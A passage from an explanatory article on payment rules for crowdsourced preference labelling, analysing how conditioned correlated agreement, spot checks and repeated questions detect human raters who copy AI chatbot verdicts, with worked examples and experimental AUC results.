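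A copier and a careful rater match on 65% of pairs. Given how often each picks each answer within a group, they would match on 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 63.5% by chance. The difference is 0.015.

| What a rater does | Average score if all peers are careful | Average score if all peers copy with fresh queries |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Copies, with a fresh query for each pair | 0.015 | 0.045 |
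| Repeats the requester's AI answers exactly | 0 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 0 | 0 |

Everyone copying is still an equilibrium, because a rater who reads carefully while the others copy scores less than they do. Under ordinary CA, raters earn more when everyone copies than when everyone works honestly, whatever the multiplier. Here the requester can reverse that by setting the multiplier high enough. Careful work by everyone scores 0.09 more per pair than universal copying but costs each rater $1 in effort, so raters are better off all working than all copying if the multiplier is above $11.11. At $12, they net 62 cents per pair if everyone works and 54 cents if everyone copies.

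The honest equilibrium also costs less to sustain. When all peers are careful, reading scores 0.12 more than copying, so the multiplier has to exceed $8.33 instead of $33.33. At $12, careful work remains the better choice until about 24% of a rater's peers copy. Under ordinary CA, even with a multiplier of $67, careful work remains the better choice only if no more than one peer in 22 copies.

A requester can try to remove the remaining 0.045 by asking the AI each question several times. If the variation between queries is random and equally likely on every pair, the majority of three answers almost always matches the AI's usual verdict, and grouping by that majority cuts the copiers' score to about 0.003. The variation may instead come from a minority of pairs, with the AI's answers stable on the rest. Taking the majority doesn't help then, because copiers still tend to depart from it on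 the same pairs. The requester would have to group the pairs with split answers separately. If the AI answers like a coin flip on 10% of pairs and never changes its answer on the others, separating the pairs with split answers across three queries lowers the copiers' score to about 0.012.

### When raters use a different AI

The calculation is much less favourable if the copiers use a different model from the requester. Suppose the two models' usual answers match on 80% of pairs. This is realistic, since two models as accurate as the one in the running example would match on about 79% of pairs if their errors were as correlated as Kohli found AI judges' errors to be on preference pairs.

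If the variation between queries is random, each copier's label differs from their model's usual answer about 2.6% of the time, so it matches the requester's answer on about 78.5% of pairs. Based on that rate alone, two copiers within a group would match each other on 0.785² + 0.215², or about 66%, of pairs. But because they use the same model, they match on 95%, so each earns about 0.29 on average, more than twice what careful raters earn. Grouping by the wrong model removes only the part of the copiers' agreement that their model shares with the requester's.

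Zhang and colleagues suggest that a requester who doesn't know which AI model the raters use can calculate the score separately for each likely model and keep the lowest result. Careful raters should do reasonably well on every calculation, while someone who copies one of the listed models should do badly on the calculation for that model. In the example, including the copiers' model would bring their score back down to 0.045, and careful raters would stay at 0.135 if both models are equally accurate.

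Copiers can regain a little by switching between models. If we ignore variation between queries and each copier picks one of the two models at random for every pair, two copiers match on 90% of pairs within a group formed by either model's answers. Their habits alone would produce 82%, so they average 0.08. The requester could instead group pairs by the combination of both models' answers. Where the models disagree, copiers then answer at random and score zero, while careful raters still average about 0.124. But each additional model doubles the number of groups, leaving fewer pairs to compare in each.

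Adding models also lowers honest raters' pay, because every score is partly luck and raters are paid on the lowest of several. A long list may include one model that predicts people especially well, and careful raters' pay then depends on their score against that model. Even a long list doesn't help against raters who copy from a model that isn't on it.

### When the AI predicts people well

Careful raters earn less as AI improves, even if their own work doesn't change:

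| AI's match with the majority preference | Careful raters' average score | Multiplier needed to repay $1 of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | $5.56 |
| 75% | 0.135 | $7.41 |
| 90% | 0.065 | $15.43 |
| 95% | 0.034 | $29.24 |

These multipliers only ensure that careful work scores higher than guessing. The copiers' score of 0.045 depends on how consistently the AI answers, and it doesn't fall as the AI gets more accurate. Once the AI matches the majority preference on more than about 93% of pairs, raters who all run their own new queries score higher than raters who all read the pairs, unless the requester also removes the variation between queries.

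Some of this decline is reasonable. If an AI predicts 95% of people's choices, a human label adds little on most pairs. But nobody knows in advance which pairs make up the other 5%, so raters have to read every pair, which takes as long as it did before.

Zhang and colleagues warn of a different problem on tasks where models clearly outperform people. Suppose one of two answers contains a convincing false claim that an AI would catch but most readers would miss. If two readers both prefer that answer, they reject the AI's correct verdict for the same wrong reason, and the rule rewards them. Zhang and colleagues therefore intend the method for subjective questions and for tasks on which human experts set the standard.

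### The conditions behind the guarantee

Y is the truth, Z is the requester's AI answer, and Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the AI verdicts that two raters could copy. Zhang and colleagues assume that the careful signal and the AI verdict are related only through Y. If the same things fool people and chatbots, this assumption isn't quite right, and the rule will deduct some of the agreement that honest raters earned by reading.

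They then make two approximate independence assumptions:

$$\big|P(Z_i, Y \mid Z) - P(Z_i \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid Z)\big| \le \varepsilon_i$$

$$\big|P(Z_i, Z_j \mid Y, Z) - P(Z_i \mid Y, Z)\,P(Z_j \mid Y, Z)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Under the first condition, a requester who already has its own AI answer would learn almost nothing more about the truth from a copier's verdict. Under the second condition, two copiers' verdicts are almost unrelated once the requester's answer and the truth are fixed. If both errors were zero, consulting the AI would be like tossing a private coin. The earlier garbling argument would then apply again, and mixing the verdict into a careful label could only lower the score.

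With small errors, copying can help a little. For two possible answers, the theorem sets the margin at

$$\hat\varepsilon = 4\varepsilon + 12(\varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_j)$$

If careful raters score above this margin, every naive strategy pays less than honest work, and any other strategy pays at most this margin more than honest work.

The margin is very conservative. In the running example, suppose the requester's AI chose A. The majority prefers A 75% of the time, a fresh query gives A again 95% of the time, and both happen 72.5% of the time. If the two were independent, both would happen 71.25% of the time, so εᵢ is 0.0125. With two copiers, those errors alone add 12 × 0.025 = 0.30 to the margin, which is more than careful raters' entire score of 0.135. So the theorem guarantees nothing here, even though the requester has asked the right AI and honest work clearly scores higher than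 copying.

Applying the theorem requires a small correction, because mutual information as the paper defines it is twice the average score. The paper sums the absolute differences between the joint probabilities and those expected from unrelated labels, which gives 0.27 for the careful raters. The payment includes only the positive differences, so their average score is 0.135. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it is the halved score that has to exceed the margin.

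### Combining the AI's verdict with careful work

The strong assumptions are there to rule out raters who do the work and then combine their judgement with the AI's. In the counterexample from Zhang and colleagues, raters answer a yes-or-no question and say no only if their own judgement and the AI's verdict are both no. One version of it gives these results within each group:

| Both raters report | They match on the same question | Expected from their habits | Score |
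|---|---|---|---|
| Their careful judgement | 90% | 62% | 0.28 |
| The AI's verdict | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| No only if both are no | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

When the first rater's careful judgement is no, the second's is always no too, but a careful yes is less reliable. With the AI's verdicts, yes is the reliable answer and no is the less reliable one. The combined report uses the careful no and the AI's yes, so the two raters never disagree.

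This example breaks one of the paper's rules, because the first rater's careful no never occurs together with an AI yes, even with the truth held fixed. The conclusion still holds in an example that obeys the rule. Suppose the raters in the running example all get identical verdicts from an AI that differs from the requester's AI on a random 5% of pairs. They read both answers, then report A if they agree with their AI and B if they don't. Two raters match whenever their careful judgements match, which is 68% of the time, but the match rate expected from their habits within a group is now only 53.6%. Each scores 0.144 instead of 0.135, and the requester can no longer tell from the labels which answer anyone preferred.

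Few raters would do all the work and then scramble the result for such a small gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a second result that covers only naive strategies, which mix honest labels with copied or random ones. This result needs a much weaker condition. Two careful raters must score higher with each other than two copiers do, and higher than a copier does with a careful rater. The running example meets this condition if everyone uses the same AI, since 0.135 is more than both 0.045 and 0.015. The condition fails with the different AI, where copiers score 0.29. Tests on real labels support the weaker condition much better than the two independence assumptions.

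The proof works because mixing strategies only averages their scores. The best-paid combination must therefore be two raters who both work, two who both copy, or one of each. Universal honesty pays more than the alternatives, but universal copying can still be an equilibrium.

Preference labels have an advantage over yes-or-no questions here because a requester can shuffle the two answers separately for each rater, so that "A" refers to the same answer for two raters only half the time. Raters who report "A" whenever they agree with the AI then produce labels unrelated to each other's. With two answers and separate shuffling, any way of combining a careful judgement with an AI verdict amounts to a random mixture of honest, copied, reversed and random labels. None of these mixtures can beat honest work if the weaker condition holds. Shuffling doesn't protect labels such as "safe" or "unsafe"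 in this way, because their meanings are fixed.

### When the requester supplies the suggestion

If the requester shows every rater a suggested label, it knows what they saw and can group pairs by that suggestion. It doesn't have to guess which AI they used or account for variation between queries. A rater who accepts every suggestion then scores zero.

A rater who checks each suggestion and accepts the right ones can also be underpaid. For raters who make their errors independently, the score depends on the difference between how often they reject wrong suggestions and how often they reject right ones:

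$$2a(1-a)\,\big[P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})\big]^2$$

Here a suggestion is right if it matches the majority preference, as it does on 75% of pairs. The table compares four groups of raters, each scored against peers who work the same way.

| How the raters work | Reject wrong suggestions | Reject right suggestions | Match the majority preference | Ordinary CA | Conditioned CA |
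|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suggestion and read carefully | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| Check it, and reject only when they find a real fault | 50% | 0% | 87.5% | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Defer to it on half the pairs, read the rest | 40% | 10% | 77.5% | 0.245 | 0.034 |
| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0.50 | 0 |

Conditioned CA corrects the worst fault of ordinary CA, which pays the most to raters who accept everything. It also penalises over-trust, which ordinary CA rewards. But the checkers in the second row produce the best labels and earn less than raters who ignore the suggestion. With a single multiplier, a rater would earn more by ignoring useful help.

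A rater who checks a suggestion and accepts it submits the same letter as one who accepts it without checking. The requester can therefore recognise checking only from the suggestions a rater rejects, and a good assistant makes few suggestions worth rejecting. When 95% of suggestions are right, even checkers who catch half of the wrong ones average only about 0.024. Zhang and colleagues leave distinguishing harmful copying from productive collaboration to future work.

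### Paying for written reasons

A requester can get more information from each rater by asking for a written reason along with the choice. Two raters who both choose A may have noticed the same false claim or just liked the tone, and their choices don't show which. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) develops a payment rule for written reviews that can avoid paying for what a reviewer could have learned by skimming.

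Their rule returns to Miller and colleagues' forecasting method. Nobody could write down the probabilities that this method needs for free text, so Lu and colleagues have a language model estimate them. They give the model one reviewer's text together with a *synopsis*, a summary that anyone could have read, such as a paper's abstract. They then calculate how probable the model finds the peer's review:

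$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{peer's review} \mid \text{rater's review},\ \text{synopsis})$$

A review that only restates the abstract scores about as low as an empty one, because the model already has the abstract. Identifying a gap in the proof earns more because it raises the probability the model assigns to the peer's comment about the same gap.

The guarantee assumes that the model's estimates are close to the true probabilities, which Lu and colleagues call a strong assumption, and that skimming reveals only part of what careful reading does. Under these assumptions, if the peer reads carefully and reports honestly, a rater who does the same outscores a skimmer by at least the information that careful reading adds beyond the synopsis and the skim, minus the model's error. The multiplier must be large enough that this gain covers the extra effort. If the synopsis captures everything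 a skimmer would learn, the guaranteed reward for skimming disappears, but the guaranteed extra reward for careful reading over skimming stays the same.

Writing style can distort the estimates, because two reviewers who use the same stock phrases make each other's text more predictable. Lu and colleagues first had a language model rewrite every review in a standard form and remove summaries of the paper. They then used the openly available model Llama 2 to calculate the probability of the peer's rewritten review word by word.

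They tested the rule on 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, before AI-written reviews were common. When they replaced a human review with one that GPT-4 had written from the paper, the average score fell, and it fell further with the weaker GPT-3.5. The drop was larger when the rule used the abstract as a synopsis. Each comparison replaced one review and kept a human peer, so the test resembles a lone copier among honest raters. A group of copiers might still predict one another's reviews well. Both models are old, and a newer one might write reviews that predict human comments much better.

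For preference labels, the requester could use an AI's comparison of the two answers as the synopsis. A rater who pasted in a similar comparison would add little to it, while two raters who noticed a fault that the AI missed would both gain. As with the letter labels, the synopsis has to resemble what copiers' chatbots write, and careful raters may miss things an AI would notice. The requester also needs at least two written reasons for each pair of answers.

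Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler method for text. A language model marks each review as positive (1), negative (−1) or silent (0) on each topic in a fixed list. The requester scores an AI-written review the same way, subtracts from each rater's list of scores the part that points in the same direction as the AI's, and compares what is left with a peer's remainder. A rater whose opinions closely follow the AI's has almost nothing left to match. Their theorems don't cover this version, because opinions on different topics in one review are neither independent nor alike.

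## How well does conditioning find copiers in real preference data?

In the June 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested conditioned correlated agreement (conditioned CA) on labels from real people. Nobody knew which raters, if any, had copied an AI, so the researchers treated the existing labels as careful work, replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, and checked whether the cheaters got the lowest scores.

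### Real labels, simulated cheaters

Their most relevant dataset has 10,461 preference comparisons. Raters from Prolific compared answers by two different language models and marked their overall preference on a five-point scale, with a tie in the middle. Two ordinary raters and two experts judged each comparison. Each rater judged about 180, which implies a pool of roughly 230 people.

The other labels concern 3,459 comments posted under political news in August 2021. Five Mechanical Turk workers read each comment and said whether it was hateful, whether it was offensive and whether it was toxic. Zhang and colleagues treated the answers to each question as a separate dataset, so they had four datasets in all.

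They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and three small open models, Gemma, Phi and Mistral. Each model labelled every question three times. One set of labels stood for the requester's own AI answers and the other two for what copiers would submit.

The simulated cheaters came in three types. Copiers submitted the AI's label on every question. Random cheaters drew labels at the frequencies found in the dataset. Biased cheaters gave the most common label 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. Each type made up between 0 and 20% of raters, and the mix varied from trial to trial.

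### Do the assumptions hold?

The strong guarantee for conditioned CA doesn't apply to these data. Even when the copiers and the requester used the same model, the copied labels within each group of questions remained related to each other and to people's labels.

The results were better for the weaker guarantee, which covers raters who mix honest labels with copied or random ones. It requires two careful raters to outscore a copier paired with a careful rater, and they did in every dataset when the copiers and the requester used the same model. They also have to outscore two copiers, and did so in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. The exception was GPT-4 on preference comparisons, the combination that matters most here.

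The table gives average scores on the preference data, which are half the mutual information that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Model used by requester and copiers | Two people | Two copiers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.113 | 0.128 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.133 | 0.113 |
| Gemma | 0.142 | 0.123 |
| Mistral | 0.143 | 0.118 |
| Phi | 0.142 | 0.124 |

Random labels would give about 0.025 on this measure, because chance patterns in a limited sample look like a weak relationship.

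The running example underestimated how well copiers would score. In it, careful raters averaged 0.135 and copiers 0.045. Real people scored about the same as those careful raters, but simulated copiers scored far more than 0.045. If everyone copied GPT-4, each rater would earn slightly more than if everyone worked honestly, and no multiplier could reverse that. Asking GPT-4 each question several times and putting the comparisons with split answers in their own groups might lower the copiers' score, but these experiments used only one answer per question.

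As expected, people earn least when the requester groups by GPT-4, which predicts human preferences better than the small models do.

Conditioning still made a large difference. Before it, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other, so even a lone copier would probably have outscored a typical expert under ordinary CA. After the researchers grouped questions by separate GPT-4 answers, people's labels were more closely related to each other than to the copier's.

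When raters copy different models, the results depend on which model's answers the requester uses. If one rater copies GPT-3.5 and another copies GPT-4, their average score is 0.099 when the requester groups the preference comparisons by GPT-3.5's answers, but only 0.036 when it groups them by GPT-4's. In the published tables, at least one of the two copiers always uses the requester's model, so the tables leave out the harder case from the running example, in which both copiers share a model that the requester didn't use.

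### The methods it competed with

Zhang and colleagues compared conditioned CA with four other scores. Two of them, output agreement and ordinary CA, use only the raters' labels and appeared earlier as payment rules.

A third is the *Dawid-Skene method*, which dates from 1979 and estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together. It starts with a guess at the answer to each question and then repeats two steps:

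1. Work out how probable each answer is, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
2. Re-estimate how often each rater is right, using those probabilities in place of an answer key.

Suppose two raters who seem to be right 60% of the time choose A, and one who seems to be right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of these labels is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is right and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is right. The method therefore gives B an 80% chance, although most raters chose A. In the next step, this question counts in favour of the third rater and against the other two. The process stops when another round doesn't improve the fit.

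This works well against people who guess, because their labels don't fit any consistent set of answers. It can't detect a copier whose AI is usually close to the consensus, like the one in the running example, because that copier would look almost as reliable as a careful rater. If enough raters copy, the method may also treat the AI's verdicts as the right answers. It would then rate copiers at about 97% and careful raters at 65%.

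The last method, *conditioned agreement*, uses the requester's AI answers more simply. It counts a match between two raters only if both contradict the AI. In the running example, two careful raters match this way on 19% of pairs, while a careful rater and a copier do so on only 2.5%, so copiers are easy to detect. But a rater who tosses a coin contradicts the AI half the time and matches a careful rater on 17.5% of pairs, almost as often as another careful rater would. Conditioned CA avoids this problem by subtracting the matches that come from contradicting the AI often.

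### Detection results

The researchers measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a random original rater scores higher than a random copier. The table gives the average AUC on the preference data for each model the copiers used. In the worst tenth of trials, the AUC fell below the number in brackets.

| Model copied | Output agreement | Ordinary CA | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned agreement | Conditioned CA |
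|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.45) | 0.85 (0.77) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 (0.67) | 0.86 (0.69) | 0.96 (0.91) | 0.88 (0.76) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Mistral | 0.86 (0.66) | 0.89 (0.75) | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.93 (0.88) |
| Gemma | 0.80 (0.58) | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.76 (0.62) | 0.92 (0.86) |
| Phi | 0.85 (0.68) | 0.82 (0.63) | 0.97 (0.94) | 0.82 (0.63) | 0.93 (0.88) |

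Conditioned CA did much better than the other methods against GPT-4 copiers. In the worst tenth of trials, every other method fell below 0.5, so cheaters outscored the original raters more often than not. A requester who used those methods' scores to dismiss the lowest scorers in those trials would have done worse than one who dismissed people at random.

The Dawid-Skene method did as well or better against the other four models. These models probably disagreed with people so often that a copier looked like an unreliable rater, which the method is built to find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that older methods also tend to do better when there are few copiers, or when most of the cheaters are random or biased.

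The GPT-4 row is the better guide to the present, because raters now use chatbots far stronger than any of the five. A copier with a good chatbot will look like a careful rater. However, conditioned CA performed worst against GPT-4 on preference data, so its AUC against a current chatbot could be below 0.85.

On the social media comments, conditioned CA had a smaller advantage against GPT-4 copiers. Its average AUC was between 0.85 and 0.94, only 0.01 to 0.02 above ordinary CA's. It had the highest average AUC, or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. Its advantage was more consistent in bad cases. Its 10th-percentile AUC across trials was 0.71 in its worst combination, while every other method had a combination where this figure was 0.45 or lower. This consistency is useful to a requester who doesn't know what kinds of cheaters it has.

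All of these figures combine copiers with random and biased cheaters, who are easier to catch. On average, copiers made up about a third of the cheaters. A score that ranked honest raters above the other two types 95% of the time would reach an overall AUC of 0.85 even if it ranked them above copiers only 65% of the time. The actual accuracy against each type is unknown, but the score may well be less accurate against copiers than the overall AUC suggests.

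Honest raters also differ more than in the running example. With 180 comparisons each and one penalty question per comparison, a careful rater in that example would outscore a copier about 95% of the time. In a sample trial with GPT-4, the original raters scored higher on average than every type of cheater, but some scored below the cheaters' average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these low scorers had already been cheating, or that they had received unusually difficult questions.

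### How much to ask the AI, and which one

The requester doesn't have to run its AI on every question. With copiers fixed at 15% of raters, the AUC rose as the share of questions with AI answers increased from 20% to 100%. AI answers to half the questions were enough to beat ordinary CA in every case but one (hatefulness labels with GPT-3.5 copiers), and 20% was sometimes enough. For the preference data, half means about 5,200 AI queries. These cost little compared with four human labels on each comparison, so most requesters could query the AI about every question.

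Choosing the right model to condition on is harder. To address this, Zhang and colleagues keep each rater's lowest score across the likely models. They tested this with simulated copiers who chose at random between two models, and the requester had answers from both. Conditioned CA was again the most reliable method across different shares of copiers. The experiment didn't include copiers who used a model that wasn't on the requester's list.

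The researchers argue that a wide variety of chatbots would be less of a problem, because raters who each copied a different one would appear as outliers under the Dawid-Skene method. This holds only if the chatbots make different mistakes and differ noticeably from the human consensus. Kohli found correlations among AI judges from seven companies, which makes the first condition doubtful, and the second becomes less likely as models improve.

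They also tested their text method on reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2024, using GPT-4 to mark each review's opinions on 19 topics. The method detected cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly. Penalising reviewers for resembling the AI was much less dependable, because it does nothing about people who answer at random.

### What an AUC of 0.85 would mean for raters

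A requester who wants to act on these scores has to choose a threshold and flag everyone below it. As an illustration, suppose there are 1,000 raters, of whom 100 are copiers, and that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The AUC then determines how many copiers each threshold catches:

| Share of honest raters flagged | Honest raters flagged (of 900) | Copiers caught at AUC 0.85 | Copiers caught at AUC 0.70 |
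|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| 5% | 45 | 43 | 18 |
| 15% | 135 | 67 | 38 |
| 30% | 270 | 83 | 59 |

At the 15% threshold, the requester flags 202 people, and two thirds of them are honest. A stricter threshold flags fewer honest people but misses most of the copiers. If the AUC for copiers alone were 0.65, the requester would catch only 31 of them at the 15% threshold. Honest people also make up a larger share of those flagged when copying is rare. With 20 copiers among the 1,000 raters and an AUC of 0.85, the requester catches 13 copiers and flags 147 honest people at the same threshold.

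An honest rater who loses work this way has little chance to appeal. The evidence against them is a number that depends on other people's labels, and their own list of A's and B's can't prove that they read the answers.

Waiting for a second batch of labels helps if low scores are due to bad luck. If the two scores were independent, only about 20 of the 900 honest raters would fall below the 15% threshold twice, along with 44 of the 100 copiers. But some honest people will score low every time, and more data only makes their low scores more certain. In the running example, the careful rater with unusual tastes, who matches the majority preference on 60% of pairs, averages 0.045 under conditioned CA, which is closer to a copier's 0.015 than to the 0.135 of other careful raters.

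Wrongful removals fall most heavily on raters with minority preferences, so they would change the data as well as harm the people removed. MIT News reported in February 2026 that MIT researchers found that removing a tiny fraction of the votes on platforms that rank language models by users' votes can change which model comes first. The result may not carry over to reward models, which learn from their labels differently, but it is still a reason to worry about both the copiers a threshold misses and the honest raters it removes.

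The scores are easier to justify for deciding whose work to examine. In the illustration, a third of the raters flagged at the 15% threshold are copiers, compared with a tenth of all raters. A reviewer who starts with the flagged group will find copiers more than three times as quickly as one who picks raters at random.

### How real copiers may differ

The simulated copiers were in some ways easy to catch. They copied every label, whereas a real rater may read some pairs and copy the rest. In the running example, a rater who copies half the time averages 0.075 among careful peers. With 180 comparisons and one penalty question for each, a careful rater would outscore that rater only about 80% of the time. The simulated copiers also got their labels from the same prompt as the requester. Real raters write their own prompts, and different wording may produce answers that the requester's queries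 predict less well.

Errors in the original labels could have the opposite effect. The preference raters came from Prolific, where researchers have found AI use in written tasks, so some of the supposedly honest raters may also have been copying. If a tenth of them were copying and scored the same as the simulated copiers, a measured AUC of 0.85 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.89 for telling the honest raters from the simulated copiers.

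None of the simulated raters looked at an AI's answer and then made up their own mind. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (2024) describes an experiment with such raters, who judged whether statements were true. Those who saw information from a language model tended to rate statements as more truthful than they were, and wrong AI labels misled them. Raters like these do some of the judging themselves, so their scores would probably fall between those of careful raters and copiers. A threshold would catch some of them, but the requester couldn't use it to determine whether they needed a warning or better training.

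The raters in these experiments also had nothing to gain from a higher score, because they had finished their work before anyone calculated the scores. If pay depended on conditioned CA, copiers would have a reason to look for a chatbot that the requester hadn't thought to query.

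## Do trusted checks work better than comparing raters with each other?

A score based on other raters' labels is only as reliable as those labels. If enough raters copy an AI, careful work loses money under ordinary correlated agreement (CA), and conditioned CA prevents this only if the requester has guessed which AI they copy. A requester can avoid depending on peers by comparing some labels with those of a *trusted evaluator*, someone it knows has read the answers. Each comparison is called a *spot check*.

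### Paying for agreement with someone who has read the answers

In the second half of their 2016 paper, Gao and colleagues propose a simple scheme. The requester checks each label with probability p, and raters don't know in advance which labels it will check. If it checks a label, it pays the rater for agreeing with a trusted evaluator. Otherwise, it pays a flat sum.

The flat sum is the same for careful and careless work, so the checks have to cover the whole cost of effort. The smallest share of checks that does this is

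$$p = \frac{\text{cost of effort}}{\text{careful rater's pay when checked} - \text{best lazy pay when checked}}$$

Suppose the trusted evaluator in the running example judges as well as a careful rater. The requester pays $100 a point, using the same form of payment as Dasgupta and Ghosh but with the evaluator in place of the peer. A careful rater averages $18 per checked pair, a copier $15 and a guesser nothing. The requester has to check 1/18 of pairs, or about 6%, to make $1 of effort worthwhile compared with guessing, and a third of pairs to make it worthwhile compared with copying.

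In this example, the evaluator is no better than a careful peer at telling careful raters from copiers, but always reads the answers. Careful work therefore earns the highest reward whatever the other raters do, even if they copy. Gao and colleagues report that such a scheme worked well over three years of peer grading in a large class.

### When peer prediction increases the number of checks

Gao and colleagues proved that replacing the flat sum with a peer prediction payment, so that unchecked labels also reward effort, can backfire. Suppose there were no checks and effort were free. If everyone using the best lazy strategy would then be an equilibrium that pays better than universal honesty, the mixed scheme needs at least as many checks as the flat-sum scheme to make honesty the best equilibrium for every rater.

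The requester can keep raters effortful by making the lazy equilibrium pay less than honesty or by eliminating that equilibrium. Either way, the checks have to make up for the effort that honesty takes and for what raters gain on unchecked labels by being lazy together. Raters gain nothing this way if unchecked labels pay a flat sum.

In the running example, suppose the requester pays for unchecked pairs by ordinary CA at $6 a point. Universal copying pays $1.62 more than universal honesty on each of these pairs, so honesty pays better overall only if

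$$3p - 1.62(1-p) \ge 1$$

That requires checks on about 57% of pairs, compared with 33% under the flat sum. Raising the CA payment to $100 a point increases the required share to 93%.

If the requester is confident that nearly everyone else is honest, the comparison instead favors the mixed scheme. Honesty then has to be an equilibrium but not the only one, and the mixed scheme at $6 a point achieves this by checking 29% of pairs.

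Gao and colleagues found that every universal peer prediction rule they knew of, including CA, met their condition if raters share a lazy signal that is equally likely to take any value. Conditioned CA, a later rule, does not meet the condition when the requester uses the same AI as the copiers, because careful raters then outscore copiers. When the copiers use a different AI, they can outscore careful raters, and conditioned CA meets the condition.

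### How many checks is a peer worth?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, challenge the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure a payment rule's value as the share of questions that an inspector who knows every true answer would have to check to do equally well. A value of 0 means the rule is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it is as good as checking every question.

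"Equally well" can mean that the same total prize money sustains the same effort, that scores follow the quality of each rater's work equally closely, or that scores have the same *sensitivity*, which is how fast a rater's average score rises with effort, divided by how much luck typically moves the score. Xu and colleagues prove that the last two measures are equivalent when there are many raters and scores are normally distributed. In their simulations, both measures also predicted the prize money needed to sustain effort.

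The simulation had 50 raters who each labelled 50 of 500 questions, with five raters per question and four possible answers. The error rates came from a real Mechanical Turk dataset. The requester ranked raters and paid them by how many others they beat. With everyone at 60% effort, correlated agreement (CA) worked as well as checking slightly under half the questions, while output agreement and the peer truth serum worked better than checking 60%. The determinant rule did badly because its scores were noisy. All the rules were equivalent to fewer checks when raters made little effort, since their peers' labels were then noisy too. CA improved as each rater answered more questions.

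These figures are high, but the requester buys five labels per question. With 500 questions, that means 2,000 extra ordinary labels instead of roughly 250 expert ones. The simulated shirkers answered at random, so the results provide no evidence about copiers.

Xu and colleagues trace their disagreement with Gao and colleagues to three assumptions in the earlier paper. Two are that payments add up question by question, rather than being set by a tournament, and that the size of the payment is fixed. In fact, a requester can check less often by raising the dollar value of a point. At $1,000 a point, the running example needs checks on only one pair in 30. Average pay stays the same but depends more on luck. Over 100 pairs, a careful rater expects $600 from the checks under either version, but luck typically moves that by about $400 at the lower value and $1,290 at the higher one.

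The third assumption is that all lazy raters see the same signal. Xu and colleagues object that this builds the conclusion into the theorem, but they concede that the theorem could still be a very strong criticism wherever low-effort signals exist, such as when a rater judges chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound. AI copying fits the assumption well, so their high values for peer prediction probably don't apply to AI copying.

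A requester could still adapt their method to measure the problem. The method estimates sensitivity without an answer key by adding random noise to one rater's labels and recording how far the score falls. The requester could instead replace some of the labels with an AI's verdicts. If the score rises, the rule is rewarding copying.

### Asking the same question twice

An expert who checks preference labels may have different tastes from the rater, so Liu and colleagues suggest using each rater as their own expert. The requester shows some pairs twice and records how often the rater gives the same answer both times.

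Their model has a rater who reads a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. Whether the requester compares labels with an expert's or with the rater's own earlier answers, the chance of a match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

The number c measures how clearly a check reveals effort. In the running example, a careful rater matches a trusted evaluator on 68% of pairs, so c is 0.36. If a careful rater repeats their own answer 90% of the time, c is 0.8 for repeated pairs. In Liu and colleagues' calculations for four preference datasets, repeating pairs generally worked better than expert checks, especially where most pairs were close calls. Repeating pairs also requires no experts, and it is fair to a careful rater who likes short answers when most people like long ones.

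Copying defeats this method. In the running example, a copier who asks the AI again gets the same verdict on 95% of pairs, compared with 90% for the careful rater. Solving the formula for η gives 1.125, which would mean the copier read 112.5% of the pairs. A copier who still has the first chat open can repeat every verdict exactly. A rater who always picks the longer answer also passes.

### Bonuses and proportional pay

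Liu and colleagues also ask how to turn such checks into pay. They compare a *binary contract*, which adds a fixed bonus if the rater passes a test, with a *linear contract*, where pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. Their benchmark is a requester who can see each rater's effort directly. A requester who has to rely on n checks per rater does worse, by an amount that shrinks as

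$$\text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\,n} \qquad\qquad \text{bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}$$

These are rates for large n, so they show how fast the loss falls but not its size in dollars. I is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much one check reveals about a rater's effort near the level the requester wants:

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

In the running example, if the requester wants raters to read 90% of pairs, I is about 0.14 for a trusted evaluator's check and 1.33 for a repeated pair. One repeated pair therefore gives as much information about coin-tossing as about nine trusted checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter under linear pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus. No other contract makes the loss fall at a faster rate than linear pay does.

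The loss arises because Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike uncertain pay, so the requester has to compensate them for the risk of bad luck in the checks. More checks make linear pay steadily more predictable. But under a bonus, a rater who is sure to pass has a reason to ease off until passing is in some doubt again, so the pay stays uncertain. If raters cared only about average pay, as most peer prediction proofs assume, the right linear contract would eliminate the loss with any number of checks.

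Better contracts don't help if the check measures the wrong thing. When the requester pays for consistency, the copier in the running example earns more than the careful rater under linear pay. Extra checks make that result more certain.

### Golden questions and what they catch

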